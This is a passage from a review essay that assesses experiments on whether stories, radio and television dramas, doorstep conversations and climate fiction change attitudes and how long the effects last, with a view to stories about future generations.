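Sample size probably explains more than any of these. If the true effect is d = 0.22, Experiment 2 had only about a one in three chance of detecting it. Its result is compatible with anything from a small negative effect to about d = 0.3. The two British comparisons with an unrelated text average about d = 0.2 when weighted by sample size, almost exactly the Polish figure. The two teams reached different conclusions, but their data are consistent with the same small immediate effect.

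### Does concern spread beyond the animal in the story?

Małecki and colleagues were struck that a story about one monkey changed people's answers to questions about whaling and drug testing. The result held when they left out a question about rights for apes. They also noted the objection that the suffering of one fictional monkey is a poor reason to change one's mind about real whalers.

Three of the texts that failed to raise concern for animals in general did raise it for the species they described. The researchers gave 170 students the Walker, Dostoyevsky or Saunders text, or the Higgs article, and asked only about horses or only about dogs. Each of the three texts had an effect of roughly d = 0.6 to 0.7. This suggests that a story can raise concern for one species without raising it for animals in general. But the groups had only about 34 people each, and the researchers devised the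 new questions after the earlier failures. No student answered both sets of questions, so the comparison is across separate experiments.

Experiment 3 in Britain was a better test because every participant answered separate questions about animals, monkeys, lizards and nature. Fiction readers scored higher on all four. People who read the lizard fiction were more concerned about monkeys than people who read the lizard non-fiction, by 0.38 points on the seven-point scale. The monkey fiction raised concern for lizards by 0.19 points and the lizard fiction raised it by 0.52. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant, so a story may or may not raise concern less for animals it isn't about. The fiction may also have put people in the mood to agree with any compassionate statement.

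In Experiment 1a, readers of the fiction were much more likely than readers of the factual description to say they had imagined being in Clotho's position (d = 0.72). But the groups did not differ significantly in their sympathy for animals in general, or in how much of a mental life they thought monkeys have. General sympathy was already around 6 out of 7, which left little room for it to rise.

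Readers' sense of kinship with the animal may also matter. Małecki and Sorokowski gave 479 students either an unrelated text or one of nine versions of Fallaci's report, with a chimpanzee, parrot, pig, lizard or other animal as the victim. Concern rose more among readers who thought the animal was closely related to humans, but its actual evolutionary distance from humans made no difference. Since students judged how closely related the animal was after reading, some may have rated it as closer because the story had moved them.

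In these studies, concern spread only among animals and nature. The only test of whether a story about people increases concern for animals used the scene in *Crime and Punishment* where Raskolnikov kills a pawnbroker and her gentle half-sister with an axe. Its readers became no more concerned about animals. For the opposite effect, the questionnaire for Krajewski's fans included a statement that cultural minorities deserve protection, but the published paper analyses only the seven questions about animals. Neither team used the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which would have covered both animals and human outsiders.

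### How far this carries over to future people

Future people have an advantage over lizards in kinship, since they will be human. Labeling a story as fiction may not weaken its effect either. Małecki and Sorokowski told some students that Eisnitz's account came from a detective novel and others that it was journalism, and found no significant difference in its effect. This is encouraging for anyone writing stories about the future, which have to be fiction. But those students knew that horses and slaughterhouses exist and could look up any details they doubted, while readers of a novel set in 2300 have nothing to check it against.

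Future people are also unidentified, so readers' concern for an invented character must extend to billions of strangers. A similar step failed in Experiment 1a, even though readers already knew and liked real animals. The number of future people may make this harder. According to CHERI, a meta-analysis of 41 studies by Butts and colleagues found that people are less willing and less likely to help when there are more victims, although their empathy does not decline in the same way. A reader could therefore feel for future people as a group and still do less for them than for one named girl.

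The stories also differ in who is to blame. Clotho's tormentors are villains, and Małecki and colleagues warn that a story in which sympathetic characters harm an animal might not have the same effect. Much of the harm people today may do to later generations comes from ordinary activities like driving and heating a house. A truthful novel about that harm would have to show people much like its readers as responsible, and none of these experiments tested such a story.

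## How long the effects of radio, television and film dramas last

The experiments with animal stories rarely followed readers for longer than a week, but researchers who study radio, television and film have sometimes waited as long as two years to measure effects. Governments and charities commission many of these dramas, for instance to encourage cancer screening or reduce violence against women, and short-lived effects are of little use to them. Practitioners call such programmes entertainment-education, or edutainment.

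### The average effect of a drama

Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, combined 77 randomised comparisons involving 24,380 participants in 12 countries. The dramas range from short videos and podcasts to radio serials and feature films. Roughly half of the findings concern dramas commissioned to change minds, and the rest ordinary entertainment, including dystopian films such as *The Hunger Games*. The two kinds had almost the same average effect.

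Across the 63 comparisons in which the control group saw nothing or something unrelated, people who had watched or heard a drama ended up, on average, 0.236 standard deviations closer to its message than the control group. A randomly chosen audience member would have about a 57% chance of being closer to the message than a randomly chosen member of the control group. The effect of 0.236 is larger than the 0.14 that Wimmer and colleagues found for reading fiction, but the two figures measure different things. Researchers who test a drama about HIV ask about HIV, whereas many of the reading experiments tested general abilities.

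| Rahmani and colleagues' estimates, compared with no message or an unrelated one | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.236 | 0.139 to 0.332 |
| Beliefs | 0.316 | 0.082 to 0.550 |
| Intentions | 0.299 | 0.114 to 0.484 |
| Attitudes | 0.276 | 0.149 to 0.404 |
| Behaviour | 0.210 | 0.008 to 0.411 |
| Priorities | 0.163 | −0.129 to 0.455 |
| Perceived norms | 0.058 | −0.185 to 0.301 |
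| Measured immediately | 0.268 | 0.168 to 0.368 |
| Measured after a delay | 0.199 | 0.033 to 0.364 |
| Laboratory experiments | 0.322 | 0.188 to 0.455 |
| Online experiments | 0.276 | −0.018 to 0.570 |
| Field experiments | 0.112 | −0.080 to 0.303 |

Perceived norms are people's impressions of what others do or approve of.

A positive number means that the audience moved towards the drama's message, even if they did not become kinder or better informed. For example, the pool includes experiments on whether conspiracy thrillers make people believe in conspiracies, and an increase in belief counts as a positive effect. Where it was unclear which way a drama should push its audience, Rahmani and colleagues recorded the size of the change and ignored its direction. This can only raise the average, because changes that might have counted as negative are counted as positive.

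The gap between laboratory and field experiments matters more for anyone hoping to influence the public. People in a laboratory watch the whole film because a researcher has asked them to, while people at home cook, talk over the dialogue or change the channel. The field estimate is less than half the overall one, and its interval includes both zero and effects as large as 0.3. The settings may not explain the whole gap, because researchers also chose different dramas and subjects for the field. But Rahmani and colleagues cite an experiment by Wilke, Green and Tan in which the same story had a stronger effect in laboratory-like conditions than in the field.

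### Do dramas change what people think is important?

Only four of the studies measured priorities. Their average effect was 0.163, with an interval from −0.129 to 0.455, and the individual estimates ranged from 0.035 to 0.686. Rahmani and colleagues calculate that four such studies could reliably detect only effects of about 0.37 or more, which is larger than the average effect on any other outcome. These results therefore can't establish whether dramas raise the importance people give an issue as much as they change attitudes, or not at all.

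Almost everyone already believes that nuclear war would be terrible. Campaigners want people to rank it above problems that feel more urgent, and to vote or give money accordingly. In experiments that Iyengar, Peters and Kinder published in 1982, television news changed which issues people had on their minds without changing what they thought about them. Drama may do the same, but almost nobody has tested this, and for anyone concerned about long-term risks it is the most important gap in the evidence.

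Rahmani and colleagues also found few stories that changed people's values in general. Attitudes usually shifted only on the issue in the story. If this holds for stories about the future, a drama about a flooded city may make viewers more worried about floods without making them care more about future generations. Petterson and colleagues found a more hopeful result in experiments with stories about monkeys and lizards, where concern for one animal sometimes came with concern for others, but they tested readers only once.

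### Why similar effects at two times do not show that effects last

The average effect was 0.268 when researchers measured it immediately and 0.199 when they measured it later. These averages come largely from different studies, with different dramas, audiences and topics, so we can't conclude from them that three-quarters of a drama's effect lasts.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a five-minute clip moves viewers by 0.27 on the day, and the effect is gone a month later. A year-long serial moves listeners by 0.50, and 0.20 remains a month after the last episode. If researchers test the clip only on the day and the serial only after a month, the same-day average will be 0.27 and the one-month average will be 0.20. These are close to the real averages, even though one effect disappeared and the other shrank by more than half.

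The real studies do differ in ways like this. For instance, all the online experiments measured effects immediately. Researchers who can afford to find participants again months later may also be able to afford a longer or better drama, which would make effects seem to fade less than they do. Effects could also seem to fade more than they do, because field experiments tend to find smaller effects and may be more common among the studies with a delay.

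The averages are also imprecise. If we treat them as independent, the interval for the difference between them runs from about −0.10 to 0.23, so the true difference could be zero or most of the initial effect. "After a delay" covers everything from one week to two years, so we can't use the figure of 0.199 to estimate how much of the effect is left at any particular time.

In almost all the studies that questioned the same people again later, the effect had declined, according to Rahmani and colleagues, though in some of them part of it remained more than a year later. They say that newer studies fit the same pattern, including their own trial of a radio drama about early and forced marriage in rural Tanzania. So a drama's effect can last, but it will usually be smaller than what researchers measured right after the drama ended. More than half of the studies in the pool measured effects only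 then.

### Stories compared with plain information

*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 studies to compare how persuasive stories and other messages are over time. Participants received either a single story or a non-story message. Each study measured persuasion immediately afterwards and at least once more, between one and 180 days later, with an average delay of 62 days.

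| Advantage of stories over other messages | Immediately | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All stories | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Fiction only | 0.07 (−0.04 to 0.18) | 0.08 (−0.002 to 0.17) |
| True stories only | 0.09 (−0.004 to 0.19) | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.18) |

The numbers in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The average for all stories is higher than for either kind because it includes studies that did not specify whether the story was true.

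The row for fiction is the relevant one for stories about future people, and it shows a small advantage at best. The estimates for fiction and true stories are very close, so this is not a reason to prefer true stories. Oschatz and Marker report a significant difference between the two after a delay, but only four studies used true stories.

These figures measure the gap between two groups, so they do not show how much of either message's effect lasted. If a story's effect fell from 0.40 to 0.30 while a leaflet's fell from 0.26 to 0.14, the gap between them would grow from 0.14 to 0.16. Still, a gap after two months means that the story continued to have more effect than the leaflet.

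Oschatz and Marker conclude that the advantage persists, but they also found that it shrank by a significant 0.002 per day of delay. They describe this decline as close to zero, but at that rate an advantage of 0.16 would disappear in less than three months. The estimate comes from comparing different studies with different delays, so it has the same weakness as the averages in Rahmani and colleagues' pool. It is still a good reason not to assume that the advantage lasts for six months.

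All but two of the studies were about health. Someone who sees a story about cancer screening can book an appointment the following week, which gives them a reason to remember the story and keep agreeing with it. A story about the welfare of people in 2300 doesn't offer its audience an equivalent step to take.

The pooled studies also give only weak support to the idea that stories persuade by absorbing people. Stories absorbed people more than other messages did, but this contributed only about 0.01 to their advantage immediately afterwards, while everything else contributed 0.13. Oschatz and Marker detected no contribution from absorption after a delay, but few of the studies had measured absorption, so they could have missed a modest one.

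Rahmani and colleagues similarly compared film, television and radio stories with messages that had the same content. Across 14 comparisons, they estimated the advantage of stories at 0.231, but the interval (−0.133 to 0.595) included zero. None of these studies measured priorities. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) reviewed 30 earlier reviews and found that stories were generally more persuasive than other messages, but it found mixed evidence on whether they were more persuasive than statistics.

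The main advantage of dramas may be that people want to watch them. In one of the experiments, participants found a film story about detecting cervical cancer more interesting and enjoyable than an informational film on the same subject. Outside an experiment, people can choose whether to watch, and a slightly less persuasive message can do more good if it reaches ten times as many people. Rahmani and colleagues suggest this explanation, but none of the studies they pooled compared the two kinds of message while letting people choose whether to watch.

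### When persuasion grows: the sleeper effect

A message sometimes becomes more persuasive over time, which is called a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that the message came with a reason to doubt it, such as an unreliable source, and people forget the reason before they forget the message. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues distinguish this growth from a relative sleeper effect, in which a message from a doubtful source only loses less of its influence than one from a trusted source. Psychologists often failed to replicate the sleeper effect, and many had lost interest in it by the end of the 1970s.

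Readers of fiction know that an author may have made things up. But if they later remember what a character said and forget that it came from a story, they may come to believe it. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested this idea in Cologne with 81 people, most of them women. The researchers adapted a story about a student whose family and friends stage a fake kidnapping. In the 19-page story, characters mention 16 supposed facts, eight true and eight false. For example, a character says in one version that exercise strengthens the heart and lungs, and in the other that it weakens them.

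Fifty-eight people read one of the two versions, and a control group of 23 read an unrelated story. Half of the participants rated their agreement with statements about the 16 topics on a nine-point scale immediately afterwards, and the other half did so two weeks later. Where the story had made false claims, readers who answered immediately were 0.34 points further from the truth than the control group, and those who answered after two weeks were 0.61 points further. True claims made no clear difference at either time. A shift of 0.61 points is modest, but it came from passing remarks in a story about something else. People who enjoy thinking hard were no less affected than anyone else.

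The experiment compared 29 people with a different 29, each of whom rated the statements only once, so it did not show anyone's belief growing. A gap of 0.27 points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15, based on the standard errors Appel and Richter report). Their test for a sleeper effect did reach significance, but it also counted a slight rise in agreement with the true claims. The evidence that false claims still influenced readers after two weeks is much stronger than the evidence that their influence had increased.

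Appel and Richter also asked readers how certain they felt. Immediately after the story, readers were less certain about the topics on which it had misled them than about the others. Two weeks later this difference had mostly disappeared, as we would expect if readers had absorbed the false claims into their general knowledge. However, the change over time was not statistically significant.

No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment. *Our House of Cards*, a conference paper about political fiction, cites 2011 work by Jensen, Bernat, Wilson and Goonewardene as further evidence that the effects of fiction may grow, and notes that nearly all research on fiction and beliefs has looked only at the short term. Other evidence counts against such growth. Oschatz and Marker pooled Appel and Richter's experiment with other studies and found no significant growth in the advantage of stories.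 The Dutch experiments on empathy found a delayed effect only when absorbed readers were separated from the rest. In studies of dramas that questioned the same people repeatedly, the effects usually declined.

A campaigner therefore shouldn't count on a story's influence growing by itself. But the persistence of false claims is a problem for anyone who uses fiction to warn of a danger. Novelists invent details of how a disaster unfolds for the plot, and readers may still half-believe those details after forgetting where they came from.

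### A year of radio drama in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists in Rwanda killed more than a tenth of the population within three months, including about three-quarters of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM had spent months encouraging hatred of Tutsis. Ten years later, the organisation LaBenevolencija used radio to promote reconciliation. Its soap opera, *Musekeweya* (*New Dawn*), follows two fictional communities that fall out over scarce land and government favours until one attacks the other. The characters never mention ethnicity, because the censors would not have allowed it. A young couple from opposite sides defy their leaders and start a youth movement for peace.

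Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested the programme with 480 people in 12 communities. She matched the communities in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to hear *Musekeweya*, while the other heard a soap opera about health. Once a month for a year, research assistants played four 20-minute episodes to each group, who listened together, much as Rwandans usually listen to the radio. A research team interviewed everyone at the end of the year.

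The programme included explicit messages about how violence develops and how people recover from trauma, but listeners were no more likely than the control group to agree with any of the seven statements about these subjects. They were slightly less likely to believe that traumatised people can recover. Paluck suggests that people resist messages about things they know from experience. More than two-thirds of the participants said that relatives had been killed in 1994. One participant remembered that the violence "fell upon us like a sudden rain," whereas the programme taught that mass violence builds up gradually.

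Listeners did answer differently on questions that Paluck classified as measuring social norms. They were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and talk about traumatic experiences, and that it is not naive to trust others. They were less likely to tell their children to marry within their own group. Someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of giving that advice had about a 40% chance after a year of the programme. Listeners also reported slightly more empathy for prisoners, genocide survivors, poor people and political leaders, averaging 3.52 on a four-point scale compared with 3.41.

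Paluck concludes that the drama changed what people saw as normal rather than what they privately believed, but this depends on how she sorted the questions. Questions about what people tell their own children, or whether it is naive to trust, seem to be at least as much about people's own views as about their neighbours'. Only one question was plainly about the community as it was. It asked whether there was mistrust in the community, and the groups' answers did not differ. We can be more confident that the drama changed people's views about how to behave than that it changed their beliefs about what others think.

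The group discussions support her interpretation better. In front of their neighbours, people in the control communities often took back what they had said in private about mistrust. Flat denials of any mistrust made up 39% of their comments on the subject, compared with 7% in the communities that had heard *Musekeweya*. When the groups discussed marriage between communities, 27% of comments from *Musekeweya* listeners said that such couples set an example for others, compared with 6% in the control communities.

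As a test, the researchers gave each community the stereo and a set of cassettes at the farewell party, suggested that the group decide how to share them, and discreetly wrote down what people said. In most of the control communities, someone proposed giving the stereo to the local authority and nobody objected. People raised one dissenting opinion in total across the six control communities and seven across the six *Musekeweya* communities. The totals for comments about the group's ability to cooperate were also one and seven.

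Behaviour that people believe to be off the record is much more convincing evidence than answers to a questionnaire. But the study had only six pairs of communities, and two of them were tied on dissent. If the programme had made no difference, the other four pairs would all differ in the same direction about one time in eight. Paluck reports stronger statistical results, including a joint probability of 0.02 for dissent and cooperation together, but a finding from six pairs needs to be replicated.

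Paluck measured the drama's effects only once, at the end of a year in which participants heard new episodes every month. Nobody followed up after the episodes stopped, so the experiment does not show how long the effects lasted, and she leaves open whether the new norms would endure. The experiment does show that a drama can change what people say and do outside a laboratory, even on a subject far more painful than those most campaigns deal with.

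Rahmani and colleagues' averages show the opposite pattern, with an effect of 0.316 on beliefs and only 0.058 on norms. One possible reason is that Paluck's participants listened together. Someone who hears a whole village cheer for the young couple learns that other people approve of them too, which someone watching a film alone in a laboratory can't learn. Experience may explain the difference in beliefs. Most people have no memories that could contradict a drama about an unfamiliar disease. Nobody has memories of the distant future either, so beliefs about it may be easier to change, for better or worse, than beliefs about the genocide were.

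### Stories told on the doorstep

Some of the best evidence that a single story can have a lasting effect comes from conversations rather than dramas. In Broockman and Kalla's *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), canvassers went door to door in South Florida and encouraged people to take the perspective of others. These conversations lasted about ten minutes and reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

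Later field experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States, separated stories from arguments. Attitudes toward unauthorised immigrants did not change when canvassers used only arguments, but improved for at least four months (d = 0.08) when they also exchanged stories about personal experiences and listened without judging. Two further experiments, on transgender people, found effects of 0.08 and 0.04. With an effect of 0.08, a randomly chosen voter who had the conversation would have about a 52% chance of holding more favourable views than one who had not. These effects are very small, but they come from one conversation with a stranger, on subjects where attitudes are hard to change.

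Several parts of such conversations might reduce prejudice. People hear about the experience of someone from the group in question, and may also recall a time when they were treated badly themselves or tell a story about someone they know. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, varied these elements separately in three field studies and a survey experiment. In the field studies, hearing about another person's experience, which they call "perspective-getting", was enough by itself to reduce prejudice durably. Leaving out the prompts for people to draw on their own experiences, or on those of people they knew, did not weaken the effect.

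This is good news for storytellers, because a novel or film can imitate the part of the conversation in which people hear about someone else's experience. But the stories told on the doorstep were about real people, and a canvasser was there to listen to the reply. Nobody has shown that an invented experience, such as that of someone not yet born, has the same lasting effect.

### What helps an effect to last

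Repetition is the most obvious possible explanation. The Rwandan groups heard about 16 hours of the same story over a year, so they had time to grow attached to the characters, and some gave their neighbours nicknames from the programme. But hours of exposure cannot be the whole explanation, because 15 hours of fiction produced no measurable gain in general social abilities in the trial by Dodell-Feder and colleagues. Those participants read alone, however, and were not tested on the themes of a particular story. Neither experiment varied the amount of exposure while holding everything else constant, as a proper test of repetition would. The canvassing experiments show that a small effect can last for months without repetition.

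Whether people hear a story together or alone may matter more. Members of a group that listens together know that the others have heard the same thing, can see how they react, and go on living alongside them. If someone speaks up at a meeting and the neighbours nod, this confirms the new norm and makes it easier for the next person to speak up. The Rwandan participants also discussed the programme with people outside the experiment, which could have helped its effects last. Someone who streams a film alone has no such group to reinforce its message, and new films and news stories soon compete with it for attention.

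Everyone in Paluck's experiment listened in groups, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from listening with others. It also cannot isolate the effect of discussion, because both the *Musekeweya* groups and the control groups spent more than 60% of the remaining time after the broadcasts talking about what they had heard. The difference between them came from the content of the programme, perhaps helped by the discussion, but nobody ran a version without discussion.

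Discussion can also strengthen the attitudes a story is meant to change. Paluck cites research on small groups in which talking exaggerated members' existing attitudes, whether tolerant or prejudiced. Discussing a film about future generations might therefore make its effect last longer in a group that already cares about them, but make a group of sceptics more dismissive.

Everyday life also supported the change in Rwanda, because listeners who became more willing to trust their neighbours met them the next day and could find out whether trusting them worked. Someone who becomes more concerned about people in 2300 will never meet them, so any reminder has to come from other living people or from another story.

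## Climate fiction and worry about a warming world

People alive today are gradually causing climate change, and people born later will bear most of the harm. Climate fiction, or "cli-fi", is therefore the closest well-studied example of stories about a slow danger to later generations.

### Two short stories and a month's wait

Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, report the first experiment on the effects of climate fiction, with 1,671 Americans. One group read Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", set in a future ruined by drought. Another read Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", a realist present-day story about how people deny, avoid or accept the seriousness of climate change. The control group read a short story by David Foster Wallace. Since everyone read fiction, any difference between the groups should come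 from the particular stories rather than from reading fiction in general.

Researchers at Yale sort Americans into six groups by their views on global warming, from "Alarmed" to "Dismissive". The experiment included only the "Concerned" and the "Cautious", the two groups just below the Alarmed. These people have room to become more worried and no strong reason to resist doing so, so the results may not hold for convinced sceptics.

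Both climate stories had an immediate effect. Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test of the Effects of Reading Climate Fiction* reports that readers worried more about global warming, considered it more important, and were more likely to expect it to cause natural disasters and poverty. They were also more likely to think it would harm them and future generations. Schneider-Mayerson's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?* describes the effects as small to medium.

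The answers about future generations are weak evidence of concern, because participants said how much harm they expected, not how much it mattered to them. Someone who cares little about people in 2100 can still agree that warming will hurt them. The rise in perceived importance is more interesting, because few researchers who study dramas have measured priorities. A single short story can apparently make people give a long-term danger higher priority, at least on the day they read it.

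The two stories also had similar effects, although only Bacigalupi's is set in the future. This suggests that readers don't need to read about future people to worry about them.

A month later, the researchers questioned the same people again and found no statistically significant effects, though small ones may have remained. If the three groups were about equal and everyone had come back, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.17. Some people always drop out, so the real threshold was probably higher, and the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.1. But an effect that small would be of limited use to a campaigner who had persuaded someone to read a whole story.

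Schneider-Mayerson argues that the experiment gives a minimum estimate of climate fiction's effect, since people mostly read novels and encounter the subject repeatedly in journalism, television and film. Repetition may well help, as it may have in the year-long radio drama in Rwanda. The argument that novels have more effect because they are longer is weaker, since longer reading assignments had no larger effects in the experiments that Wimmer and colleagues pooled, though few of those assignments were whole novels.

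### A television episode, followed for ten days

*Madam Secretary* is an American drama about a secretary of state. In one episode, a typhoon threatens to destroy the island nation of Nauru, and she has to evacuate and permanently resettle the whole population. Apple TV's page for *Madam Secretary* (2019) lists the episode at 40 minutes. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact* reports a randomised trial of this episode with 1,014 people. The researchers questioned them before the viewing, immediately afterwards, and again three to five and seven to ten days later.

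The episode increased belief in climate change and related attitudes. The gains tended to decline, but many remained at the last measurement. In *Small Screen, Big Impact*, a report for the organisation Rare, Tiwathia, Thulin and colleagues report that viewers also became more worried, more certain that climate change threatens society, and more supportive of government action. They write that many of the shifts lasted two weeks, somewhat longer than the seven to ten days in the trial's own account.

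There are two reasons to be cautious about how long these effects last. When researchers measure many attitudes, some effects are likely to remain statistically significant partly by chance. Participants also answered the same questions four times in less than two weeks, so some viewers probably remembered and repeated the answers they gave after the episode. That would make a passing reaction look like a settled attitude. People are less likely to remember their answers after a month.

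At first sight the television trial contradicts the experiment with short stories, but the two results are compatible. Suppose that a story has an initial effect of d = 0.30, and that the effect halves every ten days. These figures are invented, but they show what ordinary fading would look like:

| Time since the story | Remaining effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Same day | 0.30 |
| 10 days | 0.15 |
| 30 days | 0.04 |

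A trial of about a thousand people who had all answered the same questions beforehand would have a good chance of detecting the effect at ten days. Neither experiment was large enough to detect 0.04 reliably. Researchers using the two schedules could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same story. Studies suggest that the effects of warnings against climate misinformation follow a similar timetable. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) cites earlier work that found no significant decay after a week, and other research suggesting that decay may become detectable after two weeks.

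The medium may matter as well, since a television episode shows faces and flooded streets that readers have to imagine. The two teams also asked about different things. The *Madam Secretary* episode shows a government responding to a disaster, and viewers then said whether they supported government action, so the questions closely matched the plot. The readers of the short stories mostly answered questions about what global warming would do. The difference in timing is enough to explain the results by itself. Nobody has tested a story and an episode with the same questions on the same schedule, so we can't say how much the medium or the choice of questions contributes.

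### Accurate journalism fades too

Fading is a weakness of stories in particular only if the effects of other messages last longer. For comparison, in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022), Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood randomly varied what Americans read about climate change and questioned them in four waves, the last with 2,898 people. Articles about the science made people's beliefs more accurate and increased their support for government action, even among Republicans and people who did not believe that humans cause climate change.

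Both effects declined in the later waves. Opinion pieces that cast doubt on the science weakened them further, though news about conflict between the parties did not. In George Washington University's *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content*, Porter calls the gains "fleeting" and says sceptical articles almost eliminated them.

Participants in this experiment learned facts, which can be easier to retain than a mood. If even accurate knowledge fades, it is unsurprising that the effects of two short stories disappeared within a month, and such fading is not specific to fiction. The experiment also suggests that both fiction experiments overstated the stories' effects, because the researchers didn't expose participants to opposing arguments. Outside an experiment, someone who finishes a climate novel may soon hear from a climate sceptic.

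The immediate effects of factual messages are also modest. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (2025), 935 American sceptics each read one newspaper article, either about climate change or on another subject. The climate articles moved them by 0.072 standard deviations on an index of beliefs, policy support, actions and donations. Nearly all of this came from a change of 0.230 in how urgent they thought the problem was. An earlier experiment, *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* (2016), found that telling people how much scientists agree changed their beliefs in the short run but did not increase their support for policy or willingness to donate.

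### People who choose to read climate novels

Most people choose the novels they read, unlike participants in experiments, who read what researchers give them. Schneider-Mayerson (2018), in *The Influence of Climate Fiction*, surveyed 161 Americans who had read at least one of 19 works of climate fiction and compared them with 205 other people. He recruited both groups through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The most widely read of the 19 works was Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior*, in which a Tennessee woman finds a huge swarm of dying monarch butterflies.

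The readers were younger and more liberal than the comparison group. About 17% of the readers called themselves conservative, compared with nearly 30% of the comparison group. The readers were also more worried about climate change, with about 72% concerned a fair amount or a great deal, compared with 57% of the others. The books may have made them more worried, but Schneider-Mayerson thinks that most were concerned already, because the blurb on the back cover usually makes the subject clear.

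Conservatives who did read the books were mostly unmoved. One found the collapsing Europe of Antti Tuomainen's *The Healer* so exaggerated that it reinforced her low opinion of politicians who warn about the climate. Another liked Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior* but discounted the danger to the butterflies because she knew Kingsolver's views. Exceptions included a conservative from Washington who found one book, a history of civilisation's collapse written as if from the future, entirely believable.

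Many readers said the novels had made the future easier to picture. "It made me think in the future," one Californian wrote about *The Healer*. In Colby College's *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?*, Schneider-Mayerson says people described the characters "as if they were their own descendants". This is among the most direct evidence that fiction can connect readers with people not yet born, but it relies on self-reports and has no comparison group. Readers might also come to care more about their own descendants without caring more about future people in general. They might, for example, save money for their own grandchildren, which wouldn't help other people's.

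When Schneider-Mayerson asked readers how the book had made them feel, only 26% of the responses were even slightly positive. Readers called themselves "helpless", "guilty", "depressed" and "unsafe". He worries that such feelings will lead people to avoid the subject, and some answers support this concern. A man who had read a thriller about failed climate negotiations wondered whether humanity deserved its fate. But the survey recorded feelings and remembered actions only once, so it cannot show that readers who felt worse did less.

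Readers mostly reported small, private actions. Almost half had discussed the book with friends or family, which may be the most useful result, since people who worry about global warming often never mention it. Others drove less, ate less meat or used less water. A teacher in Texas said that *Flight Behavior* had made her reconsider her priorities and that she had switched to recyclable shopping bags. *The Healer* deeply moved a chemist, who began thinking about how to survive in a world like the novel's.

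A second survey suggests that novels do little to correct people's ideas about which responses to climate change are effective. In January 2018, Schneider-Mayerson asked 86 readers of Bacigalupi's novel *The Water Knife* to rank possible responses by effectiveness. They ranked recycling well above everything else, including voting, and put flying less near the bottom. A control group of 183 people gave similar rankings. A story can make people want to act, but they then do whatever they already believed was effective.

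### When readers become afraid of the victims

*The Water Knife* also shows how a story can increase worry without increasing sympathy. It is set a few decades from now, when permanent drought has led states in the American Southwest to close their borders. Migrants from Texas crowd into Phoenix, where water is scarce and gangs fight. According to Schneider-Mayerson, some readers felt for the migrants and were troubled by the contrast with rich people in safe, self-sufficient buildings, as Bacigalupi intended. Just as many felt grateful for their own comfortable lives.

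A cashier in Pennsylvania who called himself very liberal went from feeling grateful to feeling afraid as he thought about people without clean water and what they might do to him to have his for an hour. "That thought frightens me," he wrote. Schneider-Mayerson warns that such novels may encourage readers to support closed borders and authoritarian leaders. His warning is still a hypothesis, because the survey was small and nobody has measured how often this happens.

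The possibility matters for stories about any future catastrophe. A novelist who wants to show how bad things could become will usually describe desperate people, and in a thriller those people are dangerous. Some readers may identify with them, while others will imagine defending themselves against them. If a questionnaire measured only worry, researchers would count both kinds of reader as successes.

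### *The Day After Tomorrow*

In the film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming disrupts ocean currents, and much of the northern hemisphere freezes within days. Warming could weaken those currents, but it could not bring on an ice age in a week. The film therefore raised the question of whether people would believe its account of how the climate works, as well as whether it would make them take climate change more seriously.

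Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans after the film's release. Those who had seen it were more worried about global warming than those who had not, and gave the issue higher priority. But viewers had chosen to see the film, so some of them may have been more concerned beforehand.

In *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), Lowe and colleagues found that British viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* were more concerned about climate change after seeing the film, but considered extreme events less likely. The viewers also had trouble telling the science from the drama. Believing in the film's sudden freeze should have raised their estimates, so it seems that the exaggeration made some of them doubt the real risks too. One reader in Schneider-Mayerson's 2018 survey had a similar reaction to a Kim Stanley Robinson novel, which he compared to the film: "that would suck, but it'll probably never happen."

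Viewers may still come to believe a film's false claims later. False claims still influenced Appel and Richter's readers after two weeks. Questioning viewers soon after a film, while the special effects are fresh in their minds, could miss this kind of later influence.

People still remembered *The Day After Tomorrow* 18 years after its release. When the Norman Lear Center (2022) asked American audiences to recall depictions of the climate crisis, they most often named that film and *2012*, whose disasters have nothing to do with climate change. Part of the reason is that there were few others to recall, since only 2.8% of the scripts the centre examined mentioned the climate. But naming *2012* suggests that people remembered the disasters better than their cause.

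Studies of newer productions have not settled whether such films persuade. For *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, Merry and Payne surveyed 2,045 people and compared those who had watched the 2021 satire with those who had not. Here again, the two groups may have differed before anyone watched the film, because viewers chose to see it. The Norman Lear Center's *Climate Change & Storytelling* describes a study of *Extrapolations*, a television series about a future ravaged by climate change. Viewers felt that the series had shaped their knowledge and attitudes, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

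### Do hopeful stories work better?

Because many readers of bleak novels feel helpless, some researchers and activists recommend stories in which people act successfully against climate change. The best test would be to give two large groups the same story with different endings and question both again after a month, but the available experiments are less direct.

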